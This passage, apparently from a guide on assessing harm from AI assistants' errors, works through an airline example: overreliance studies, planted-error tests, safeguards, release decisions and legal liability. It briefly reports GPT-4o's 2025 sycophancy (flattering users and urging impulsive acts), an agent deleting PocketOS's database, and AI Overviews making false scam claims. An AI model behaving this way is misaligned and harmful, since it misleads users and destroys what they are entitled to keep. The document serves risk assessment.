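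5. Give the decisions a cost. Participants could have a $20 budget, keep what they don't spend, and lose $8 if they book on the strength of a refund that doesn't exist.
6. Record which fare people book, whether they open the link or phone the airline, and how sure they are.
7. *Debrief* everyone afterwards, which means telling them what the test involved and which answer was false. Staff should give them the correct rule in writing and pay them the full $20, so that nobody loses money because the airline misled them.

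The debriefing also has to reach people who leave early. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, 101 people dropped out after the opening survey. Someone who dropped out of the airline's study could leave believing that it offers a 90-day refund and rely on that for a real trip. For the same reason, the consent form should say that all bookings are pretend and that nobody should use the answers to plan travel. The airline should never plant errors in live customer conversations.

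To calculate Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, the airline would also have to ask participants what they believe before they open the chat. But answering first might make them think harder than a customer would. Comparing the three groups avoids this problem, although it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

Illustrative results might look like this:

| Group | People who book expecting a refund that doesn't exist |
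|---|---|
| Assistant with the false rule | 90 of 150, or 60% |
| Assistant with the correct rule | 6 of 150, or 4% |
| No assistant | 15 of 150, or 10% |

The first row matches the airline's guess of 60% and narrows the plausible range from 40–80% to about 52–68%. But 10% of people make the same mistake without any assistant, so the false answer causes about 50 of the 60 percentage points. If the airline counts only the losses the assistant causes, its monthly estimate falls from 36 people to 30.

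The people in the second row misread or ignored a correct answer, so an accuracy test would miss them. If all 4,000 refund conversations a month were like this one, about 155 people would hold a false belief despite a correct answer (4% of 3,880), compared with 72 who got it from a wrong answer. The total of 227 is still well below the 400 who would have made the mistake with no assistant. An airline could fairly say that the assistant helps customers overall, but it would still be responsible for misinforming 72 of them.

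### Why people accept wrong answers

A chatbot's confident tone seems to sway some people. When they explained their decisions, two participants in Bean and colleagues' study seemed to treat the model like a person, and one said it had "seemed pretty confident".

It is less clear that a more tentative tone would help. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Participants mostly thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its advice, and tone made little difference to their opinions. Between 11% and 36% judged each piece of wrong advice to be accurate. The conversations did not vary tone and accuracy independently, no clinician checked the advice, and participants only reported what they would do. The study is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that tone matters much.

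**Fluency.** A well-written explanation can make a wrong answer more believable. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people believed long, plausible explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. For example, a false refund rule might come with the sensible reason that grieving families need time to find the paperwork. The reason makes the rule sound more official, but a language model can write one as easily for a false rule as for a real one.

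**Citations.** In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had people rate a commercial chatbot's answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were random and unrelated to the answer. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or more doubtful people may have chosen to check. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt a link to a page that contradicted its answer, and such a link may reassure customers who never click on it.

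**Past accuracy.** People who catch an AI system in an error may stop using it even when it is right, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. But they have to notice the error first. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants got no feedback, and those who saw more faulty answers were not significantly less confident in their work. Average confidence was 77% among people with access to the chatbot and 65% in the control group, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In a later experiment, participants were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they were right. Faulty answers still lowered their accuracy. An airline customer who is given a false refund rule gets much slower feedback, because the error only becomes clear when the claim is rejected weeks later.

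Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring overreliance becomes more important as AI improves, because the remaining errors get harder to detect. They are probably right about detection, but better accuracy can still reduce the total harm. If the airline's error rate falls from 3% to 1%, and growing trust raises the share of customers who act on a wrong answer from 60% to 90%, the number who act on a false refund rule each month falls from 72 to 36. Even if that share rose from 60% to 100%, it would offset at most a 40% cut in errors. The harm could still grow if customers also gave up the phone calls and other checks that now prevent some losses.

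### When employees rely on the assistant

Call-centre workers know the airline's rules better than customers do, so they should catch more errors. But they also use the assistant all day, have targets to meet, and don't lose any money if the answer is wrong.

The field experiment in which consultants did worse with AI help was an early sign that professionals also rely too much on AI. Newer studies test this more directly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised simulation in which doctors interviewed virtual patients with or without live AI suggestions. The researchers expected the AI to make diagnoses more accurate overall, but also to make doctors more likely to submit a wrong diagnosis that matched the AI's. The design is a good model for the airline because it measures both effects.

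Professionals can also rely on AI too little. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. An airline that trains its staff to distrust the assistant could therefore end up with more wrong answers.

**Time pressure.** In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and others unlimited time. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles where it gave a wrong answer fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. But people who opened the chat followed its wrong answers at about the same rate with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). This suggests that longer calls alone would not stop the airline's workers from repeating the assistant's errors,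 although solving a puzzle is different from looking up a rule.

**Targets and nominal review.** Review is *nominal* when an employee is officially responsible for checking an AI system's output but in practice just passes it on. Passing it on can be reasonable given the worker's targets. If 3% of refund answers are wrong and each answer takes a minute to check, a worker spends about 33 minutes checking for every error found. A worker with 60 refund calls a day would spend an hour to catch about two errors. That hour counts against the worker's targets, and the two callers who benefit won't know that the worker caught an error.

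Managers can make this worse if they cut the time allowed for a job because the AI works quickly, as Siddique warns they might. The warning is theoretical, but it is plausible at a call centre that introduces an assistant to shorten calls.

Staff may also lose the knowledge they need to notice errors. Shaw and Nave cite 2025 research reporting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopies can get worse at performing them without it. Call-centre workers could therefore do better on a test in their first week with the assistant than on the same test a year later.

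None of these studies involved call-centre staff, so the airline would need its own test. Actors could make ten practice calls to each of 40 workers, and the staff version could give a false answer in two of every ten. The workers should know that practice calls happen but not which answers are false, and managers shouldn't use the results to discipline anyone. The airline would record whether each worker corrects the error, whether they open the policy page, and how long they wait before reading out the answer.

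Half of the workers could do the test with their normal call targets and half without. If the first group catches 6 of its 40 planted errors and the second catches 18, the targets probably cause many of the misses. If both groups catch about 6, the workers may not know the rules well enough to notice a false one, or they may have stopped looking. The airline can find out which by giving them a short quiz on the rules without the assistant.

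## Choosing safeguards and deciding on release

The airline has an estimate for each step between a refund question and a lost $400. The assistant gets 3% of refund answers wrong, and 60% of customers who get a wrong answer act on it. For half of those customers, nobody steps in to prevent the loss. A safeguard can lower any of these numbers. Safeguards that work earlier in the chain depend less on customers noticing that something is wrong.

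### Preventing the wrong answer or action

The surest safeguard is to drop the use. According to Medical Brief, Google removed several AI-generated health summaries from its search results after investigations found inaccuracies. Microsoft advises companies to rethink a feature they can't defend without unacceptable harm to people, instead of accepting the risk by default. The airline could stop its assistant from answering questions about oxygen, but the assistant would fail to recognise some of them. A passenger it turns away may also ask a general chatbot that doesn't have the airline's rules.

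A company can restrict what a system that acts on its own is able to do. Microsoft recommends giving an AI system access only to the tools it needs and requiring a person's approval for risky or irreversible actions. These controls limit the damage when a model misinterprets its task. At PocketOS in April 2026, an access token without permission to delete storage would have prevented the agent from deleting the database. But such restrictions don't help when an assistant gives a customer a false refund rule, because it is the customer who then makes the booking.

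To get the rule right, the airline could have its assistant quote the policy verbatim. Many assistants already search a company's documents before they answer, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The model usually still writes the answer in its own words, and *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that this can't guarantee a faithful copy of the source. In a verbatim system, the software finds relevant pages, a model marks the passages that answer the question, and the customer sees those passages, so the model can't invent a refund rule.

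A system that only quotes its sources can still choose the wrong passage. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for about 114,000 research papers and reports a test on 20 questions. The system retrieved five passages per question, and the researchers judged only 47 of the 100 relevant. The best model at marking the useful words in a passage scored 53.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both marking useless words and missing useful ones. An airline should expect better results, because refund rules are much easier to search than research papers and the researchers found it difficult to agree on what was useful. But the answers are "hallucination-free", as the paper promises, only in the sense that every word comes from a source. An exact quotation can still be wrong if it comes from an outdated policy page or leaves out the sentence with the deadline.

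The airline could also have a second model check each answer before the customer sees it. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) describes such a checker for a chatbot about Indian consumer law. It caught 81% or 94% of the false or unsupported statements, depending on the model it ran on, but about 45% of its flags were false alarms, including one on an email address that the user had supplied. The catch rates may be too high, because reviewers started from the checker's output and added what it had missed.

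Anaokar and colleagues also built checking into the chatbot and ran 30 simulated conversations with each design. Errors appeared in 60% of conversations with the basic chatbot, 57% when a model edited each reply, and 50% when a model checked each reply claim by claim. The highest and lowest rates differ by only three conversations, and the researchers used the imperfect checker to count errors. Errors per reply fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.45 with editing and 0.59 with claim-by-claim checking. These chatbots used a small, older model, and a current one would probably do better.

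### Helping people notice an error or recover from it

If some errors will get through, the assistant could show how sure it is of each answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI system that was wrong on four. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or the less certain words highlighted in colour.

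None of the displays made people more accurate. Colouring words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw scores for each step clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web less. They may have relied on the scores instead of checking. That would be unwise, because the scores came from GPT-4o mini, an old model, and language models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

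Sources and more specific advice seem to work better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. This seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' finding that even random citations raised trust. The results may depend on whether people open the source and find something useful there, which is a reason to put the dated rule in the chat window itself. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies on how people respond to AI errors, cites one in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its mistakes in three tasks. The airline could try "Please confirm refund deadlines with our staff before you book."

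Handing a question to a person helps only if that person is more likely than the AI to get it right. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those offered ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered error-free suggestions. If trained doctors can be misled in their own field, a call-centre worker who looks up the answer in the staff version probably can be too.

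Suppose the airline's assistant recognises 95% of the 200 oxygen questions a month and passes them on. With the earlier assumptions about how often a wrong answer leads to injury, the illustrative results are:

| Who answers the questions passed on | Their error rate | Average time between serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the assistant answers everything | 1% | 3.5 years |
| Call-centre staff | 0.5% | 6.6 years |
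| The airline's medical desk | 0.1% | 24 years |

In the last row, the ten questions a month that the assistant fails to recognise account for about a third of the remaining risk. Once the medical desk answers the other questions, the airline would gain more from improving the assistant's recognition than from training the desk further.

Finally, the airline can make losses reversible by honouring whatever its assistant promised. This works even if nobody notices the error until a customer makes a claim. The evidence for making losses reversible comes from cases such as PocketOS's recovered data, not experiments. But some customers never claim. If two-thirds of the 36 people who lose money each month ask for it back and get it, the other 12 still lose a total of $4,800. Refunds also can't undo harms such as a missed funeral or a brain injury.

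### Comparing a warning with quoted policy text

The cheapest safeguard is a warning. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for product designers, tells them to always display the words "AI-generated content may be incorrect. Check for accuracy." The airline could compare a similar notice with quoting its policy text:

| | No safeguard | Quoted policy text | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund answers a month | 120 (3%) | 20 (0.5%) | 120 (3%) |
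| People who act on them | 72 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 66 (55%) |
| People who lose $400 | 36 | 6 | 33 |
| Total monthly loss | $14,400 | $2,400 | $13,200 |

The effects of both safeguards are assumptions, and the airline would have to repeat its tests to measure them. But the warning would need to cut reliance from 60% to 10% to match the quoted text, and experiments give little reason to expect that.

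Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students advice that contradicted their own diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without a warning and 15.9% with one. This does not prove that warnings are useless, because the students already put little weight on the advice, the cases were deliberately ambiguous, and the margin of error leaves room for a large effect in either direction.

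A 400-person experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) produced a better result. On questions from a law-school entrance test, a reminder to verify the advice reduced the share of people who switched to wrong advice from 56% to 44%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The reminder did not make people less willing to take good advice. But on a second task, estimating quantities in pictures, it did not reliably improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. If the result from the entrance-test questions carried over to the airline, customers would still lose about $11,300 a month. The effect might also fade as people learn to ignore a warning they see all the time, which is known as *alarm fatigue*.

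Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. They add that marketing can undercut a warning, since a company that advertises its assistant as reliable invites people not to check. They also doubt that a disclaimer gives a company much legal protection.

A warning may still be worth adding because it costs almost nothing, but it is a poor reason to leave the error rate at 3%. On the illustrative figures, a warning saves customers $1,200 a month when used alone, or $200 if the airline already quotes its policies.

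### The harm that safeguards cause

Suppose the airline has a checker that catches 80% of wrong refund answers and mistakenly blocks 5% of correct ones. Each month it blocks 96 wrong answers and 194 correct ones, so two-thirds of the customers it refers to staff didn't need referring. If 90 of those 290 customers write in while the phone lines are closed, and one in ten of the 90 pays $100 more for a ticket by morning, the delay costs customers $900 a month. The 24 wrong answers that get through cost them about $2,900. The total of $3,800 is much lower than the $14,400 customers would lose without the checker, but an airline that counted only wrong answers would miss nearly a quarter of it. For someone trying to reach a dying parent, a night's delay could be much worse than a wrong answer about refunds.

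The airline could instead ask a worker to approve or reject each blocked answer. Since two out of three are fine, a worker with a long queue may start approving them all without really checking, and the 96 errors would then reach customers anyway. The airline could test for this by planting errors in the queue.

Safeguards can also make people ignore good advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding friction, such as an extra click, at important moments. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested three safeguards, one of which added friction by hinting at an answer without stating it. This made people better at resisting wrong advice, but on the estimation task the share who made any use of good advice fell from 91% to 67%. People also found the advice less helpful with all three safeguards. A customer who stops using an assistant that is right 97% of the time may well do worse.

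*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A team can easily underestimate it by multiplying the effects of safeguards that share a weakness. Suppose quoting leaves 20 wrong refund answers a month, and the airline adds a checker that catches 80% of errors. By multiplication, four would remain. But if 15 of the 20 come from out-of-date pages that the checker also relies on, it will miss all 15 and catch four of the other five, leaving 16. The airline therefore has to test the whole system with every safeguard on.

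### Deciding whether to release

For grave harms, the airline should set a fixed limit before it sees the results. In Microsoft's view, some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. The airline might decide to accept no more than one expected serious injury in 20 years from its oxygen answers. Of the three arrangements, only the medical desk meets that limit. Twenty years is a judgement, but writing it down lets a reviewer dispute it. Even at that limit, there is roughly a 5% chance of a serious injury in any one year.

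Under Microsoft's design guide, a product that scores 0 or 1 on preventing overreliance fails, whatever its overall score. This stops good marks elsewhere from hiding a serious fault. The guide rates the product's design, though, so a team would still need to test whether users believe wrong answers.

For less serious harms, the airline can compare the assistant with what customers would otherwise have. In the illustrative planted-error results, 227 customers a month would hold a false belief about refunds after using the assistant, compared with 400 without it. The airline should compare the assistant with the service people really get, including the time they spend on hold, not with an ideal employee. The comparison can also favour staff, as it would if call-centre workers got 0.5% of oxygen questions wrong and the assistant got 1% wrong.

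The airline also has to look at who gains and who bears the risk. It saves money on phone staff, and most customers get a quick answer, while the losses fall mainly on people who are grieving and in a hurry. Suppose customers who write in Polish end up with a false belief 14% of the time with the assistant and 10% without it. The overall result still looks good because the group is so small, so the airline would need separate figures for these customers to notice the increase.

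The airline should name one person to decide on release, with the power to refuse it. That person should not report to the manager whose targets depend on the launch. They need to see the test results, the remaining risks and any doubts the testers raised. If they overrule those doubts, they need to write down why. They can also approve part of a system, such as refund answers in English, and hold back the rest.

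### Can average benefit justify harm to a minority?

Some people would reject the comparison between 400 and 227 on principle. The assistant gives 72 people a month a false refund rule that they act on, and they may not be the same people who would have made the mistake without it. Nobody asked the 72 whether they would accept the risk. The airline would not take $400 from one passenger to give $50 each to twenty others, even though the total gain would exceed the loss.

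Withholding a useful service also harms people. A customer who makes a mistake for lack of the assistant loses just as much as one who makes the same mistake because of it, but the loss is harder to see because there is no chat log to attach to a complaint. A manager who counts only the assistant's mistakes will be too reluctant to release it.

The case for release depends partly on whether the airline can tell in advance who will be worse off. If the risk is spread evenly, each refund customer's chance of ending up with a false belief falls from 10% to about 5.7%, so each has a reason to want the assistant. Customers who write in Polish don't have that reason, because their chance goes up, and the airline should keep them on the existing service until it has fixed the problem. The case is also stronger if the airline finds and repays everyone who loses money, since a minority is then no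 longer left worse off for the majority's convenience. Repayment would cost $2,400 a month, which the airline could easily afford. It can't make up for a permanent injury in the same way, which is the best argument for a fixed limit.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

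Before the launch, OpenAI's tests on prepared questions generally looked good. So did its *A/B tests*, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said that it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company had to choose between good test results and a few testers' impressions. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

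Users' approval was a particularly poor guide here because people often like to be agreed with. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. User approval therefore probably helped cause the fault and later contributed to the company's belief that there was no fault.

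The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was fast, but it couldn't undo anything people had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many people were harmed. This account comes from the company itself, though it openly acknowledges overriding its testers.

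OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. It promised to treat these, along with reliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. At the airline, a call-centre worker might say that the assistant's answers about funerals sound wrong without being able to say why. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the person in charge of release could hold the launch for a few days while somebody designs a test for those answers.

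### What large companies disclose

Outsiders can rarely see how a company made such a decision, so Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied what companies say in public. They searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none.

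Among the 100 largest companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, 16% false information and only 6% overreliance. Even in sectors that experts consider extremely vulnerable to overreliance, the figure was 13%. Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with earlier research showing that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public.

The study measured only what companies disclosed. A company may manage a risk well without publishing anything about it, or publish a good statement and do nothing. The sample also left out important developers that were not publicly listed, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers emailed companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 of the 173 they reached responded.

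Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies reported some action to reduce AI risks, but they rarely gave enough detail for the researchers to match each action to the risk it addressed. "Human oversight", for example, could mean a medical desk that answers every oxygen question or a worker who approves 290 answers without reading them. The airline could publish something much easier to check: "Our assistant quotes our policy pages to avoid giving false refund rules. In testing, 0.5% of answers were wrong. We expect about six customers a month to lose money, and we will repay anyone who shows us the answer they received."

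## What law and standards require

The airline could choose to publish figures like these. Any legal duty to work them out is separate from its liability to customers it misinforms. It can owe a traveller $400 even if no law required it to assess its assistant, and it would still owe the money if it had assessed the assistant thoroughly.

### Who has to assess harm in advance

An assessor is likely to come across five sets of rules or guidance:

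- **ISO/IEC 42005:2025**, a standard from two international standards bodies, explains how to assess an AI system's effects on people and society.
- **The NIST AI Risk Management Framework** (2023) sorts the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's Generative AI Profile (2024) applies it to systems that produce text, images and other content.
- **The fundamental rights impact assessment** comes from Article 27 of the EU AI Act. Some organisations must complete one before they first use a high-risk AI system.
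- **The data protection impact assessment** comes from Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.
- **Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment** is a scored questionnaire for federal government departments.

| | Who is bound | Trigger | Error and overreliance | Status in December 2026 | Binds the example assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | The organisation's own choice | Covers system failures and foreseeable misuse | Published May 2025 | No |
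| NIST framework and profile | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | The organisation's own choice | Names both | Available since 2023 and 2024 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | First use of a high-risk system | Covers harm in general; a separate article on human oversight names overreliance | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 | No |
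| Data protection impact assessment | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | A likely high risk to people's rights and freedoms | Only if the use of personal data creates the risk | In force since May 2018 | Almost certainly, if it serves customers in the EU |
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments | Automating all or part of an administrative decision | Covers errors in decisions more than in general answers | In force since 2019, amended in 2025 | No |

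The data protection assessment is the only one the airline would probably have to do. European data protection authorities advise that a project usually needs one if it meets two of nine criteria. The assistant meets at least three, because it handles data on a large scale, uses new technology and receives health information from passengers who ask about oxygen. The assessment would have to cover the employee who opens the wrong booking. But a false refund rule is not personal data, so the airline could meet this duty in full and never examine the error that costs its customers $14,400 a month.

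Article 27 does not apply to the assistant because customer service is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It would apply to a public hospital that used AI to triage emergency patients. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the start to 2 December 2027.

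A lighter duty under the Act does apply to the web version. Since August 2026, people who interact directly with an AI system must be told that it is one, unless this is obvious. A caller who hears the assistant's answer from a call-centre worker is not interacting with it directly, so the airline need not tell that caller about the AI.

NIST's profile fits the airline's problems best. It lists twelve risks, including *confabulation* (NIST's word for hallucination) and *human-AI configuration*, which covers overreliance. The profile is voluntary, and its content may change, because in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and other subjects from the framework.

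Voluntary documents can still have some legal or commercial force. A company that wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard for managing AI, must carry out impact assessments. In Texas, a company that discovers its own violation of the state's 2026 AI law through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's profile. But that law mostly bans intentional abuses, so the defence would not help an airline whose assistant accidentally misstates a refund rule.

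### What the written assessment should contain

The binding rules specify what an assessment must cover more than how to carry it out. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, an organisation has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they face, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The GDPR requires the organisation to describe how it will use the data, judge whether that use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people concerned.

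None of these documents prescribes a way to estimate how many people will lose money because of a wrong answer. The airline could satisfy every heading with sentences such as "Customers may receive inaccurate information; staff provide oversight." A useful record has to let a stranger trace each conclusion back to its evidence. For the false refund rule, it might contain the following illustrative entries:

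| Part of the record | Entry | Closest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| System and scope | Web version, English only, with the model and policy pages in use on a stated date | Article 27: how the organisation will use the system |
| People affected | Customers asking about refunds, especially those who have to fly within days | Article 27: people likely to be affected |
| Harm and cause | The assistant reads last week's rule, a traveller pays full fare, and the refunds department rejects the claim | Article 27: specific risks of harm |
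| Estimate | 36 people a month before safeguards, plausibly 8 to 73, losing $400 each | GDPR: assessment of risks |
| Evidence | 9 wrong answers to 300 refund questions; 90 of 150 people relied on a planted error | NIST: the "measure" function |
| Safeguards and residual risk | Quoted policy text; about 6 people a month still lose money | GDPR: measures to address the risks |
| Redress | Staff honour the assistant's answer if the customer has a copy or the airline has a log | Article 27: complaints |
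| Decision | Who approved release, when, and why they overruled any objections | ISO/IEC 42005: approval |
| Review | Whenever the model or a refund rule changes, and at least once a year | GDPR: review when the risk changes |

A reviewer should look first at the entries for the evidence and the decision. Without the evidence, nobody can tell whether "36 people a month" was measured in a test or estimated in a meeting. If the record doesn't name who made the decision, the company may have described a risk that nobody agreed to accept.

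### Who pays when a wrong answer causes a loss

A customer who loses money because a chatbot misstated a refund rule usually has to rely on laws older than chatbots. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had told a customer the wrong end date for a billing period. He timed his cancellation by that date and had to pay about €18 more than he expected. The court held that this could be a misleading commercial practice even though the mistake was unintentional, affected only one customer, and concerned information he could have checked himself. A human error caused that loss, but the reasoning seems to fit an airline's AI assistant very well, including the version used by call-centre staff.

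**The Munich ruling.** A German court has since considered what a company owes to people when its AI system makes false claims about them. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above many search results. *Lawsuit concerning false AI generated statements in AI Overviews*, from Digital Policy Alert, identifies the plaintiffs as Publishing House 24 and GeraMont Publishers. According to UTS (2026), an Australian university, the false summaries appeared when someone searched for one of the publishers and followed Google's autocomplete suggestion to add "scam". *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that Google's summary wrongly described a publisher as running subscription scams and operating under changing names.

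German law had shielded Google from much of the liability for its search results, because other people write the pages it finds. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out why the court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. The overviews are in Google's own words, they contained claims found in no source, and protecting them would leave the victims of such claims without a legal remedy. As Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* explains, the publishers could not sue another website for something it had never published, so if Google was not responsible, they would have had nobody to sue.

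Google argued that users could check an overview for themselves. The court answered that an overview is a self-contained statement that readers can understand without opening anything else, and that it gave no hint it might be unreliable. It added that Google was undermining its own feature by calling it, in effect, largely untrustworthy. Users' ability to check also does little to protect a publisher, which can't make thousands of strangers verify what they have read about it.

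In an interim order, the regional court told Google to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, but awarded the publishers no compensation. Digital Policy Alert lists the injunction as in force from 28 May 2026. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify". Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that the company would appeal, and no decision on an appeal appears to have been reported.

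In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal likewise held a company liable for its automated statements and rejected the argument that people could have checked them. But it compensated a customer who had believed the statement, while the Munich publishers were harmed by what other people might believe about them.

The Munich court contrasted the overviews with ordinary search results, which list sources and quote them directly. That distinction would not help the airline if it quoted its policy pages instead, because it wrote those pages too.

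The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An AI assistant released before then stays under the older rules, although a substantial later modification may bring it under the new ones.

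The directive limits the kinds of damage that people can claim for:

| Loss | Does it count as damage? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if medically recognised |
| Damage to property | Yes, except to the product itself or to property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the data are used for professional purposes |
| Money lost without any of the above | No |
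| Loss of privacy or discrimination alone | No |

The traveller who loses $400 has no claim under the directive and must use consumer or contract law. The directive would not cover the deletion of PocketOS's business database either. It does cover the kind of harm suffered by the passenger injured after taking the wrong oxygen cylinder, but the passenger would still have to show that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

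The airline and the passenger could dispute whether a wrong answer is a product defect. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court decided that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice and not in the paper it was printed on. The new directive's introduction also states that information is not a product. The airline could argue that its oxygen answer is information, like the column. The passenger could reply that the product is the software that composed the answer, and that it malfunctioned. The passenger seems to have the better argument, since nobody at the airline wrote the answer, but courts have not yet decided the question.

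The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people prove negligence claims, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025. Purely financial losses therefore remain a matter for each country's courts.

### New York City's proposal

Small losses rarely justify a lawsuit, so perhaps only a regulator is likely to pursue them. On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service. According to the city's announcement (Newsroom America, *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal*, 2026), the rules target "doom loops" that waste time and cause financial harm. The proposal is not yet law, and the public can comment until December.

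Under rules proposed in New York City, a company would have to make clear at the start that the customer is not dealing with a person. Failing to do so would be a deceptive trade practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. Automated systems would also have to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner" (quoted in Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

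According to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), the draft would make it deceptive and unconscionable for a company to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably give people irrelevant menus or wrong answers. It would cover old telephone menus as well as AI. If customers had no way to reach a person, the city would presume a violation unless the company proved otherwise. Customers would normally reach a person by taking a single step, such as pressing 0, to join a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody was available or the queue was unreasonably long, the company could instead offer one of seven alternatives, such as a contact form or a callback within a stated time.

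The airline's overnight gap in phone support would probably be acceptable if its assistant gave customers the time the phones reopen, although that would not help someone who has to book a flight to a funeral before morning.

The draft would also require companies to count, at least once a year and among other things, conversations that the system resolved without a transfer to a person and conversations with customers who had already used it in the previous 72 hours. Brinsa argues that the second figure checks the first, because a company that counts only avoided transfers can't distinguish a customer it helped from one who gave up. But neither figure would reveal a false refund rule. A customer who believes the rule leaves satisfied and has no reason to come back within three days, and the conversation may be counted as resolved. Chatbots Behaving Badly, the site that carries Brinsa's article,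 adds that the required logs would not show whether an employee who took over had corrected the charge.

The city has some evidence that automated service does worst when customers are disputing charges. In its justification, it cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbot users got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved, but only 17% of billing disputes. Billing disputes may be harder for employees too, so the gap doesn't show how much of the problem the chatbots caused.

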